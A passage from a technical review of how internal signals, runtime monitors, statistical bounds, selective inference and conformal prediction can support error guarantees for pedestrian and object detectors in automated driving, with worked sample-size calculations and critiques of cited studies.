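Most of the failures in the ThirdEye study came from faulty networks that a developer would hopefully not release. The errors left in a finished network are rarer and may give less warning. The study also used simulated weather, and the steering network only had to keep the car on the road, with no pedestrians or other traffic. Both steering studies ran the monitors on recorded drives, so they did not test whether slowing down after a warning would have kept the car on the track.

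The detector benchmarks have a different problem, which is that a monitor could score well just by recognizing crowded scenes. They count an image as a failure if the detector missed any labelled object, however far away, and an image with 20 people offers far more chances for a miss than an image with one. Neither Zimmermann and colleagues nor Keser and Knoll report a baseline that counts the detected objects, which would show how much of the result comes from crowding.

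Tests on single images also reveal little about how long a miss lasts. In the driving example used by Salvi and colleagues, the tracking software loses a stopped car only after nine missed detections in a row, and a crash follows after five more. At ten images a second, the detector would have to miss the car for 1.4 seconds to cause a crash. A monitor that catches 85% of single-image misses might catch nearly all misses of that length if its warnings vary from image to image, but it might catch few if whatever hides the car from the detector also prevents the monitor from giving a warning. Only tests on video could show which is the case.

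### A test in a real car

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One compares the objects that a camera network and a lidar network report in the area the car is about to enter. The researchers placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network reported a truck and the lidar network reported no vehicle, so the monitor triggered an emergency stop.

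The other monitor detects camera images unlike the training data. It stopped the car for a person lying on the ground, a posture missing from that data. After the researchers retrained the system on the recorded scene, the monitor no longer raised a warning for it.

Aslam and colleagues describe this as an initial qualitative evaluation, and two staged scenes aren't enough to establish a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. The test shows that a warning can lead to braking in a real vehicle, which none of the simulator or benchmark studies tested. But both monitors use camera images or the networks' outputs, so the test doesn't show whether heat maps, feature maps or uncertainty maps can predict perception errors.

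## When is a claim drawn from an internal metric statistically valid?

Two staged stops in a car park are far too few to estimate how often a monitor fails. More data would allow an estimate, but it means little unless other people know which roads it covers and how the engineer chose the images. Sämann and colleagues hoped that internal metrics would allow "statistically valid statements", but they did not define the phrase. A workable definition is that the statement specifies five things and that they accurately describe how the data came about:

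- The population, such as all daytime images from May 2026 in which a pedestrian is within 24 metres of one of the fleet's cars.
- The sampling method, such as drawing 3,000 of these images at random after training has ended.
- The quantity, such as the share of images in which the detector misses at least one of these pedestrians.
- The bound, such as "at most 0.1%".
- The confidence level, such as 95%.

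The confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is. If many engineers each drew their own sample and computed a 95% upper bound, at least 95% of their bounds would be at or above the true rate, but any particular bound could still be too low.

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) critique the draft EU AI Act in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They call for a defined application domain, minimum performance requirements derived from a risk analysis, and a test on independent random samples. They consider it meaningless to call a test set "sufficiently representative" unless it was drawn at random from a defined distribution after training. One of the three works for the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, which could gain business from compulsory testing, but the need for random samples follows from statistics.

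Abrecht and colleagues pointed out that nobody can specify the distribution of a domain's pixels. Nessler and colleagues accept that no formula exists and ask for a written procedure instead. The procedure should explain how to collect one random case at a time, including which sensors, regions and conditions to use, clearly enough that engineers outside the project would understand it the same way.

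### How many error-free cases are enough?

Suppose a detector has an unknown error rate *p*, and an engineer tests it on *n* independent random cases. The probability of seeing no errors at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A high error rate makes a clean result unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

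With 3,000 error-free cases, the bound is about 0.1%. For a bound of one in a million, the engineer needs about three million error-free cases. If the test produces errors, the bound is the error rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many errors or fewer.

| Independent cases | Errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
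| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
| 3,000 | 5 | 0.35% |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% |

The bound never reaches zero. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) states more generally that testing can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence.

Small test sets limit what even a perfect result can show. If a detector finds all 416 clearly visible people in the foreground of Feifel's test set, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 0.7%. This bound assumes that the 416 are an independent random sample of the people a car will encounter.

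### Frames from the same drive

Engineers usually record some drives and use many frames from each, rather than drawing single images at random from a whole fleet. If low sun blinds the detector in one frame, it will probably do the same in the next. Thirty frames from one drive therefore contain less information than one frame from each of thirty drives.

The within-drive correlation ρ measures how closely errors in frames from the same drive go together. It is 0 if an error in one frame has no bearing on the others, and 1 if the detector gets all frames of a drive right or all of them wrong. With *m* frames per drive and *n* frames in total, the effective sample size is

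n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

For 3,000 frames from 100 drives, *m* is 30 frames per drive. If the correlation ρ between frames from the same drive is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 · 0.2 = 6.8, so the frames carry roughly as much information as 440 independent ones. If none of the 3,000 frames contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.7%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if the frames were independent.

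| Drives | Frames per drive | Total frames | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.2 | Bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 2,143 | 0.14% |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 441 | 0.68% |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 493 | 0.61% |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 49 | 5.9% |

Collecting ten times as many frames from the same 100 drives barely helps, because the effective sample size stays below 100/0.2 = 500 no matter how many frames the engineer adds. Collecting data from additional drives helps much more.

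The formula describes how dependence affects the variance of an average, so using it in the binomial bound is an approximation. An engineer also cannot estimate ρ for errors from a test that contains no errors. A cautious alternative is to count drives instead of frames. If none of 100 randomly chosen drives contains an error, the 95% bound on the share of drives with an error is 3%. When every drive contributes the same number of frames, the share of wrong frames cannot exceed the share of drives with an error, so the 3% bound also holds for frames, whatever ρ is.

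Binomial bounds suit yes-or-no outcomes. For other scores, such as an average deletion score or an AUROC, engineers can use the bootstrap. A program resamples the data with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, and recomputes the score. It repeats this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results give an approximate 95% confidence interval. If the data contain several frames per drive, the program should resample whole drives rather than single frames, or the interval will be too narrow.

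Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show how much such intervals can change a conclusion. Error consistency is an output metric of whether two classifiers tend to be wrong on the same images:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images by chance. If the observed share is 91%, κ is 0.5. Researchers had published such values without confidence intervals. When Klein and colleagues added them, the general gap between people and networks remained, but many reported differences between vision networks were not significant. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images.

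They also found that the bootstrap gave biased results for classifiers that were almost always right. This matters for safety, where errors should be rare. If a sample contains no errors, neither does any resample drawn from it, so the bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero, a flaw the binomial bound doesn't have.

### A claim about heat maps is not a claim about misses

The same methods apply to an internal metric. Suppose that in 150 of 3,000 independent random pedestrian detections, most of the heat lies on the background. The 95% upper bound on the share of such detections is 5.7%. This claim about the metric is valid, but it would be equally valid for a detector that found 3,000 of 3,030 pedestrians, a miss rate of 1%, and for one that found 3,000 of 4,000, a miss rate of 25%. Missed pedestrians have no heat maps, so they do not affect the 5.7%.

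| Type of claim | Example | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| About the metric | At most 5.7% of detections rest mainly on the background | A random sample of detections, with their heat maps and object outlines |
| About the link to errors | Among images with low uncertainty, the detector misses someone in at most 0.2% | A random sample of such images, with labels |
| About the error rate | The detector misses someone in at most 0.1% of images | A random sample of all images, with labels |

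*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. In one of its examples, a researcher finds that a simple classifier can read a concept from a network's activations and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept.

To get from the metric to the error rate, an engineer needs a signal that exists for every image, including those with misses, and a measured link between that signal and the errors. Take the uncertainty of a whole image. Let *h* be the share of images with high uncertainty, e₁ the error rate among them, and e₀ the error rate among the rest. Then

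error rate = h · e₁ + (1 − h) · e₀.

A large unlabelled sample might show that *h* is at most 5%. With that bound alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because e₁ and e₀ could have any value. If labelled images from the same population then show that e₁ is at most 10% and e₀ at most 0.2%, the error rate is at most 0.05 · 10% + 0.95 · 0.2% = 0.69%.

If each of the three bounds has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%, so the combined claim has only 85% confidence. For 95% confidence overall, each bound needs about 98.3%. To support the 0.2% bound for low-uncertainty images at 98.3% confidence, the engineer has to label about 2,050 of them and find no misses.

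A direct test on only about 430 random labelled images, with no misses, would give the same bound of 0.69% with 95% confidence. Measuring the link makes the internal metric usable, but does not by itself reduce the number of labels needed. Some estimators try to reduce that number by combining a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. Conformal and selective prediction use labelled data to set thresholds with a guarantee.

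The labelled data also have to come from the population the claim covers. Keser and Knoll's monitor, for example, predicted misses much better on KITTI than on BDD100K, so a link between a metric and misses measured on one set of roads may not hold on another.

### Testing a region that the network selected

Some researchers compute a p-value for a single heat map. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which should limit false positives to 5% of cases where the null hypothesis is true.

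A standard significance test is not valid for a region chosen from a heat map, because the network selects the region using the same image that the engineer then tests. For example, an image of pure noise might be divided into 100 patches, with brightness scaled so that each patch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The network highlights the brightest patch, which has a value of 2.5. If the engineer had picked that patch beforehand, a value this high would have a probability of 0.6% and would count as significant. But in 99% of such images, the brightest of the 100 patches exceeds 1.64, the usual limit for significance, so the highlighted region would pass the test even though the image contains only noise.

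Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, correct for this with selective inference. The idea is to compare the observed value only with outcomes in which the network would have selected the same region. In the noise example, suppose the second-brightest patch has a value of 2.2. The network would have selected the same patch only if its value exceeded 2.2, so

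p = P(Z ≥ 2.5) / P(Z ≥ 2.2) = 0.0062 / 0.0139 = 0.45,

where Z follows the standard normal distribution. The apparent discovery disappears. If the brightest patch had a value of 4.5, the p-value would be about 0.0002, so the correction does not hide a strong signal.

A real network follows a more complicated rule than "pick the brightest patch". Miwa and colleagues treat an image as a true signal plus normally distributed noise of known strength. The salient region consists of all pixels whose heat reaches a threshold, and the test compares the average brightness of this region with that of the same region in a reference image. The calculation has four steps:

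1. Make the heat map and record the selected region.
2. Vary the brightness difference while holding the rest of the data fixed, which turns the problem into a search along a line.
3. Find every stretch of that line on which the network would select the same region.
4. Compute how extreme the observed difference is among the values on those stretches.

Step 3 is feasible for common convolutional networks because they are piecewise linear. Along the line, the heat at each pixel changes in straight segments, so a program can calculate where it crosses the threshold. Vision transformers lack this property, so *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) searches the line with a grid that becomes finer where the selection is about to change. Its test compares the average brightness inside the attention region with the average outside it.

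In simulations with noise-only images, both methods kept false positives at the intended 5%, but the uncorrected test did not. Shiraishi and colleagues also tried a permutation test, which did not control false positives either. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of possible hypotheses, did control them but missed many more real signals. The correction is extremely strict because even a 256-pixel image has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions.

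On a brain scan without a tumour, the uncorrected p-value for a heat-map region was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.43. For an attention map on a tumour-free scan, they were 0.000 and 0.801. On scans with a tumour, all the p-values were close to zero. *si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) provides software that computes selective p-values for heat maps, anomaly detection and segmentation without a separate derivation for each network.

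### What the p-value means on the road

A low selective p-value is evidence that the highlighted region really differs in brightness from the reference image or from the rest of the picture. It is not evidence that the network relied on the region, that the heat map is faithful, or that the prediction is right. Shiraishi and colleagues describe their test as a way to use attention as reliable evidence about the network's decision-making, but rejecting their null hypothesis only supports a claim about brightness.

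The brightness test makes sense for a brain scan because a tumour changes the brightness of tissue, and a healthy scan can serve as a reference. In a street scene, almost any region differs in brightness from the rest, as pavement does from asphalt, so the test would probably give a low p-value whichever region the network highlighted. An engineer could create a reference by simulating the same scene without the pedestrian. A significant result would then confirm that the network had highlighted a place where the two images differ, but not that it would detect other pedestrians.

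None of these experiments used driving data, and the simulated images had at most 4,096 pixels, compared with about two million in a Cityscapes image. The correction matters only if the region depends on the noise in the tested image. Katsuoka and colleagues explain that the ordinary p-value is valid for a region fixed independently of that image, so an engineer who takes the region from lidar data could use the ordinary p-value.

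The idea behind selective inference applies beyond the brightness test. Feifel tested only the body parts that his network had labelled correctly, so the network's output also determined which data were used to test its activations. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) extends the method to graph neural networks, and *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends it to clusters. Tests for differences between clusters need it because grouping activations by similarity produces groups that differ, even in noise.

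### Comparison with an untrained network

A null hypothesis about the network itself is more useful to an engineer than one about brightness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper argues that methods for interpreting networks have similar problems, and it turns Adebayo and colleagues' randomization idea into a formal test.

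The engineer computes a score T for the trained network and for B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

If the trained detector has an interpretation precision of 93%, and 4 of 100 random copies reach 93% or more, the p-value is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

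In one of the paper's experiments, which all concern language models, simple classifiers used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive. They did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers using activations from 100 randomized copies of BERT. Concept vectors for "head" or "leg" come from the same kind of classifier, so they also need to be compared with results from randomized networks, since random filters may preserve enough colour and shape to separate heads from pavement.

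Fully random weights are a poor comparison for some detector metrics. D-RISE, for example, needs a detection to explain, and a detector with random weights may not produce one. The paper also suggests randomizing only some layers or using a partly trained network. It stresses that each choice tests something different, and it calls passing such a test "a low bar".

More data cannot settle every question about how a network works. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian if it finds a head or legs, and all the test images show both. The explanations "it relies on heads", "it relies on legs" and "it uses either" then predict its output equally well, however many such images the engineer collects. The paper proves this for a minimal network with two redundant paths, and shows that changing one path at a time identifies the correct explanation. For the detector, this means testing it on images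 that show only a head or only legs. Without such tests, an engineer could report a very narrow confidence interval for one explanation when several fit the data equally well.

Research on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, has similar problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that reporting unstable estimates as single values can lead to unjustified confidence in a model's safety. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits no longer holds after defensible changes to the analysis. Heat maps and deletion scores also depend on many analysis choices, including the patch size, the threshold and the values that replace removed pixels. A car maker should at least repeat its calculation with other reasonable choices and report the range of results.

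### Many metrics and one test set

Suppose an engineer tests 20 internal metrics that are all unrelated to misses and calls a link significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one metric passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In a layer with 256 unrelated feature maps, about 13 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for the metrics and to about 0.0002 for the feature maps. The test with randomized networks would need at least 5,119 copies to reach the limit for the feature maps.

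*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians should develop multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons. It adds that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will generalize. Correcting for the number of tests reduces false discoveries, but a metric that passes the corrected test may still be irrelevant to safety.

Tuning a threshold on the test set has the same effect as trying many metrics. Suppose a monitor leaves an error rate of 0.1% at every setting. With 3,000 independent images, a given setting has a 5% chance of showing no errors. If an engineer tries 50 settings with independent results, the chance that at least one shows no errors is 92%. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the real chance would be lower, but the reported bound would still be too optimistic.

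The cleanest remedy is to choose the setting on one dataset and compute the bound on another. If that is impossible, the engineer can list the 50 settings in advance and use a confidence level of 99.9% for each. The bound for an error-free setting then rises from 0.1% to 0.23%, but it holds with 95% confidence whichever setting the engineer picks. Grewal and colleagues compare monitors without such protection, since they report each monitor at the best of five thresholds.

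Nessler and colleagues apply the rule to people as well as programs. If engineers remember which test images caused trouble and change the network accordingly, information has leaked from the test into the design. They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, because developers will eventually learn something about them. They also say that only a new test can measure the true effect of a change to the network. Under certain conditions they would allow a small number of controlled updates before a new assessment, but a car maker that updates its software every few weeks would soon reach that limit.

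### Roads outside the sample

A bound applies only to the population the sample came from. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in snow and the claim's population excludes it. A 0.1% bound on the error rate then covers only the other 99% of driving. If the detector missed someone in every snowy image, the overall error rate could reach 0.99 · 0.1% + 0.01 · 100% ≈ 1.1%.

Even if the population includes snow, a random sample of 3,000 images would contain only about 30 with snow, and if the detector made no errors on them, the bound for snow alone would still be 9.5%. The engineer could instead sample 1,000 snowy images and 2,000 others. With no errors in either group, the bounds would be 0.30% for snow and 0.15% for everything else, and both would hold together with at least 90% confidence. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, they give an overall bound of 0.15%, compared with 0.10% from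 simple random sampling. Nessler and colleagues allow this kind of oversampling if the engineer adjusts the calculation and justifies it mathematically.

Nobody can sample conditions that do not yet exist, such as next year's vehicles. Nessler and colleagues describe such differences between training data and deployment as an unsolved problem for certification. Engineers can compute many internal metrics on new images without labels, so these metrics can help detect a change. But the relationship between the metric and the network's errors may have changed too. Feifel's cluster score fell less when the detector moved from synthetic to real streets than it did after a change in hue, although the detector missed far more pedestrians on the real streets. To state an error rate for the new streets, an engineer has to label a random sample of images from them.

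## Which methods turn internal signals into guaranteed error bounds?

Labelling a random sample gives a valid error rate, but it takes many labels when errors are rare and gives only a single figure for all images. Four groups of methods use internal signals, such as softmax confidence or the disagreement between random passes, to get more information from the labels. In all four, the guarantee comes from the labelled outcomes and how the engineer drew the sample. The internal signal only sorts the cases, so a poor signal makes the result less useful but not false.

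| Method | What the engineer gets | What a poor signal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | A bound on the error rate among images the system accepts | The system has to reject more images |
| Uncertainty wrapper | A separate bound for each group of similar situations | All groups get much the same bound |
| Conformal prediction | Boxes, masks or sets of classes that contain the right answer with a chosen probability | Larger boxes, masks and sets |
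| Sampling guided by the signal | An estimate of the overall error rate from fewer labels | A wider margin of error |

### Rejecting uncertain images

In selective prediction, a system uses the network's answer only if a confidence score reaches a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, choose this threshold with *m* labelled images that the network did not see in training. The engineer sets a target for the error rate among accepted images, and the algorithm looks for the lowest threshold that meets it:

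1. Sort the images by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted images and the errors among them, and compute the binomial upper bound on the error rate.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat this *k* = ⌈log₂ m⌉ times, halving the remaining range each time.

Each of the *k* bounds uses δ/k, where δ is the permitted probability that the final bound is wrong. With 5,000 labelled images, the search takes 13 steps. Suppose the final threshold accepts 4,000 images with 8 errors, an observed error rate of 0.2%. The 95% upper bound would be 0.36% for a threshold fixed in advance, but it is just under 0.5% after the search.

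The guarantee holds for any confidence score, provided the images are independent samples from the distribution the system will encounter. A good score lets the system accept many images at a low error rate, but if the score were random, no threshold could push the error rate among accepted images below the network's overall rate. Softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout did equally well on two sets of small photographs, but on ImageNet, with 60% of images accepted, the error rate was about 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with dropout.

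Geifman and El-Yaniv report bounds at 99.9% confidence, but these bounds are tighter than their formula allows. The table compares the reported bounds with the values the formula gives for the published error counts and sample sizes.

| Data | Images accepted | Errors among them | Published bound | Bound from the formula | Error rate on separate test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 3,900 of 5,000 | 31 | 0.99% | 1.5% | 0.92% |
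| CIFAR-100 | About 2,900 of 5,000 | 266 | 9.98% | 11.5% | 9.38% |
| ImageNet, correct class among the top five | About 14,800 of 25,000 | 269 | 2.00% | 2.3% | 1.89% |

The error rates on separate test images stayed below the targets, but the stated confidence is too high. The proof also has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed, although the algorithm uses the same labels to pick the next threshold and to compute that threshold's bound. An engineer can avoid both problems by choosing the threshold on separate labelled images.

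A confidence threshold also lets through errors that the network makes with high confidence. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues trained a second network to recognize images on which the first has a high loss. They tested it on traffic signs and on 10,000 small pictures of clothing. The monitor rejected 37% of the clothing images, and the error rate among the rest fell from 12.0% to 3.3%.

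That figure is an observed rate, not a bound. If the monitor and its threshold had been fixed before the test, 208 errors among 6,291 accepted images would give a 95% upper bound of 3.7%. But the error rate varies widely between classes. The monitor accepted only 111 of 1,000 coats, and the network got 29% of those wrong, compared with 26% of all coats. In a car, the class with the high error rate could be pedestrians, so an engineer needs a separate bound for them.

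For a detector, the system has to accept or reject whole images or regions rather than individual boxes, because a bound on the error rate among accepted boxes would not count any of the people the detector missed.

### A separate bound for each situation

Selective prediction gives all accepted images the same bound, even though some are much harder than others. Kläs and Sembach proposed uncertainty wrappers in 2019 to give each situation its own. A wrapper leaves the network unchanged and estimates how likely its current output is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes how engineers build one:

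1. Choose factors that affect the quality of the input, such as rain, darkness or blur.
2. Train a decision tree that uses these factors to separate cases in which the network was right from cases in which it was wrong. Each end point of the tree, or leaf, is a group of similar situations.
3. Run new labelled data through the tree and compute an upper bound on the error rate in each leaf.
4. Estimate separately how likely the input is to lie outside the conditions the system is meant for, and combine the two estimates.

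The data in step 3 must be representative of the operational design domain and must not have been used to build the tree. During driving, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current image and reports that leaf's bound.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) required at least 200 cases per leaf and used a confidence level of 99.9%. Here is what these settings would mean for a made-up tree with three leaves:

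| Leaf | Labelled cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.56% |
| Daylight, rain | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Night | 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |

The night leaf has no errors, but its bound is six times that of the dry daylight leaf because it contains few cases. No leaf with 200 cases can have a bound below 3.4% at this confidence level. For a bound of 0.1%, a leaf needs about 6,900 cases without an error. A finer tree describes situations more precisely but has fewer labels for each, so its bounds can be higher.

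Because each bound has a high confidence level, all the bounds hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence, even with 50 leaves.

The time-series version was built for traffic-sign recognition, where a car sees the same sign in several successive images. Combining the predictions for these images raised accuracy, and adding factors computed from the whole series improved the uncertainty estimates. The study used only data from within the intended conditions and left out step 4. On the road, that step is the hardest to support with evidence because nobody has a representative sample of conditions outside the intended ones.

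The original factors describe the image, not the network. Salvi and colleagues found that weather, road type and time of day predicted missed objects poorly, so a tree built on such factors alone could give nearly the same bound in every leaf. An engineer can also add internal signals to the tree, such as softmax entropy or the disagreement between passes. The bounds remain valid whether or not these signals help, and they will differ more between leaves if the signals separate errors from correct outputs better than the original factors do.

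A tree also has hard boundaries between leaves, so in the example a slight increase in rain could move the car from one leaf to another and raise the reported bound from 0.56% to 4.8%, although the image has barely changed. The 2022 study tried to reduce this problem.

### Adding a guaranteed margin to a box

Conformal prediction changes the output instead of rejecting it. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) uses it to enlarge the predicted boxes around railway signals. The method compares predicted and labelled boxes in a calibration set of labelled images that the detector did not train on. In one version, the score for each pair is the largest distance by which the labelled box sticks out of the predicted one on any side. If it sticks out by 3 pixels on the left and 7 at the top, the score is 7.

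For *n* scores and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score.

With 99 scores and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 12, the program adds 12 pixels to every side of each new box.

This works because, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case the enlarged box contains the whole labelled box. This holds for any detector and any shape of distribution, provided the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable.

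For a failure rate of 0.1%, the engineer needs at least 999 calibration cases, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error among them. The binomial bound needs about 3,000 error-free cases for the same rate at 95% confidence, but its guarantee is stronger. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 999 cases, about 37% of those sets would give a margin that fails more than 0.1% of the time, and 5% would give one that fails more than 0.3% of the time. An engineer who has only one calibration set may prefer the binomial bound.

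### Counting missed objects too

The guarantee for boxes applies only to objects the detector found. Andéol and colleagues therefore also use conformal risk control, which works on whole images and allows other kinds of error than "the box does or does not contain the object". The engineer chooses a loss, such as the share of labelled objects in an image that no box fully covers. The loss must not increase when the boxes grow. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on *n* calibration images with margin λ, and B the largest possible loss. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

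n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term assigns the new image the largest possible loss. With 999 images, a loss between 0 and 1, and α = 2%, the losses can add up to at most 19, an average of 1.9%. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 2%. The loss could also be a safety-weighted output metric that counts only pedestrians within braking distance.

The railway experiment used 3,414 images from videos of 41 French lines and allowed a failure rate of 10%. The table gives the average factor by which the sides of the boxes had to grow, with an equal margin in pixels on each side.

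| Detector | Found signals only, whole box covered | All signals, share of boxes fully covered | All signals, share of area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, as downloaded | 1.35 | Impossible | Impossible |
| DETR, as downloaded | 1.81 | Impossible | Impossible |
| DiffusionDet, as downloaded | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

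The retrained YOLOv5m has the best result in the first column but the worst attainable result in the other two. It predicted few boxes, but they were accurate. Once missed signals counted, its boxes had to be 12 or 13 times as wide and high to cover the missed signals by accident. For the first two detectors, no margin was large enough, because an image with no predicted boxes counts as a complete miss whatever the margin.

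A failed calibration is useful because it shows that the detector cannot meet the target. An engineer who looked only at the first column would have chosen the wrong detector. Andéol and colleagues extracted frames at least five seconds apart to make them less similar, but they split the data between calibration and test by image rather than by railway line. The experiment is therefore better evidence about new images from these 41 lines than about lines that are not in the videos.

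### One guarantee for a whole detector

A detector also has a confidence threshold and assigns classes, and the margin depends on which boxes the threshold keeps. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by first choosing a confidence threshold that keeps enough boxes. Given this threshold, it then chooses a margin for the boxes and a cut-off for the classes. Each box receives every class whose softmax score reaches the cut-off, so the output could be "pedestrian or cyclist".

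The calculation uses two versions of the confidence threshold. A cautious version selects the boxes during use, and a slightly less cautious one is used to choose the margin and classes. This keeps the guarantee valid even though the same images calibrate the threshold, margin and classes. The permitted failure rates for position and class are added together, so limits of 5% each give a joint limit of 10%.

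They tested the method on 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO, half for calibration and half for testing. The measured error rates were close to the targets or below them for both DETR and YOLOv8. The usefulness of the outputs varied enormously with one technical choice, the rule that matches predicted boxes to labelled ones. These are the best results for DETR with a joint limit of 10%:

| How the program matches boxes to labels | Average growth of box sides | Average number of classes per box |
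|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| By a mixture of both | 1.40 | 8.7 |

The first rule gives precise boxes but leaves more than half of COCO's 80 classes possible for each one. With the second, the class is clear, but the boxes are about 15 times too large. The mixture still leaves almost nine possible classes per box. If the joint limit rises to 20%, the mixture gives boxes 1.04 times as large with an average of 0.91 classes each, so at least 9% of boxes have no class. The guarantee allows these empty sets as long as errors stay below the limit on average.

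DETR kept about 26 boxes per photograph at the 10% limit, although a COCO photograph has only about seven labelled objects. The method limits missed objects and wrong classes but not false positives, because the mathematics requires errors to fall steadily as a setting changes and false positives do not. A car that used these boxes directly would probably brake for many objects that are not there.

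Andéol and colleagues also acknowledge that they calibrated on COCO's validation images, which may have influenced the choice of detector. If so, the calibration data were not entirely independent of the detector. An engineer has to set the permitted failure rates before looking at the calibration results.

### Masks with more than one class per pixel

For segmentation, a prediction set can be a mask that allows several classes at each pixel. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol, 2024) includes every class whose softmax score is at least 1 − λ, and uses conformal risk control to choose λ. If the scores at one pixel are 0.90 for "road", 0.08 for "person" and 0.02 for "pavement", then λ = 0.95 gives a cut-off of 0.05 and the set "road or person". Plotting the number of classes at each pixel gives an uncertainty map with a known link to the error rate.

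On Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, the network's ordinary output already satisfied a limit of 5% wrong pixels. The prediction sets averaged 1.2 classes per pixel with a 1% limit and 2.0 with a 0.5% limit. A stricter criterion counted an image as a failure if the sets missed the true class for more than 1% of its pixels, and keeping such failures to about 1% of images took 2.6 classes per pixel. When a single missed pixel counted as a failure, the masks became useless because most pixels received all the classes.

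If pedestrians fill 1% of the pixels, a network could miss them all and still misclassify only 1% of pixels. Mossina and colleagues suggest restricting the guarantee to priority classes such as pedestrians and cyclists. They also describe guarantees for video as a major open problem, since successive frames are neither independent nor exchangeable.

A car maker without access to a network's internals may have no softmax scores. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) needs only the predicted mask. It enlarges the mask in steps, each adding the pixels that touch its current edge, and calibration determines the number of steps. The added pixels correspond to the margin around a bounding box.

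A margin cannot represent some kinds of doubt, though, such as whether two parked cars that overlap in the image are one vehicle or two. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026) handle this by running the network with several settings and returning several masks. They use calibration data to find a small group of settings such that, in at least a share 1 − α of cases, one of the masks has an intersection over union above a chosen value. They applied the method to cells, fields and vehicles.

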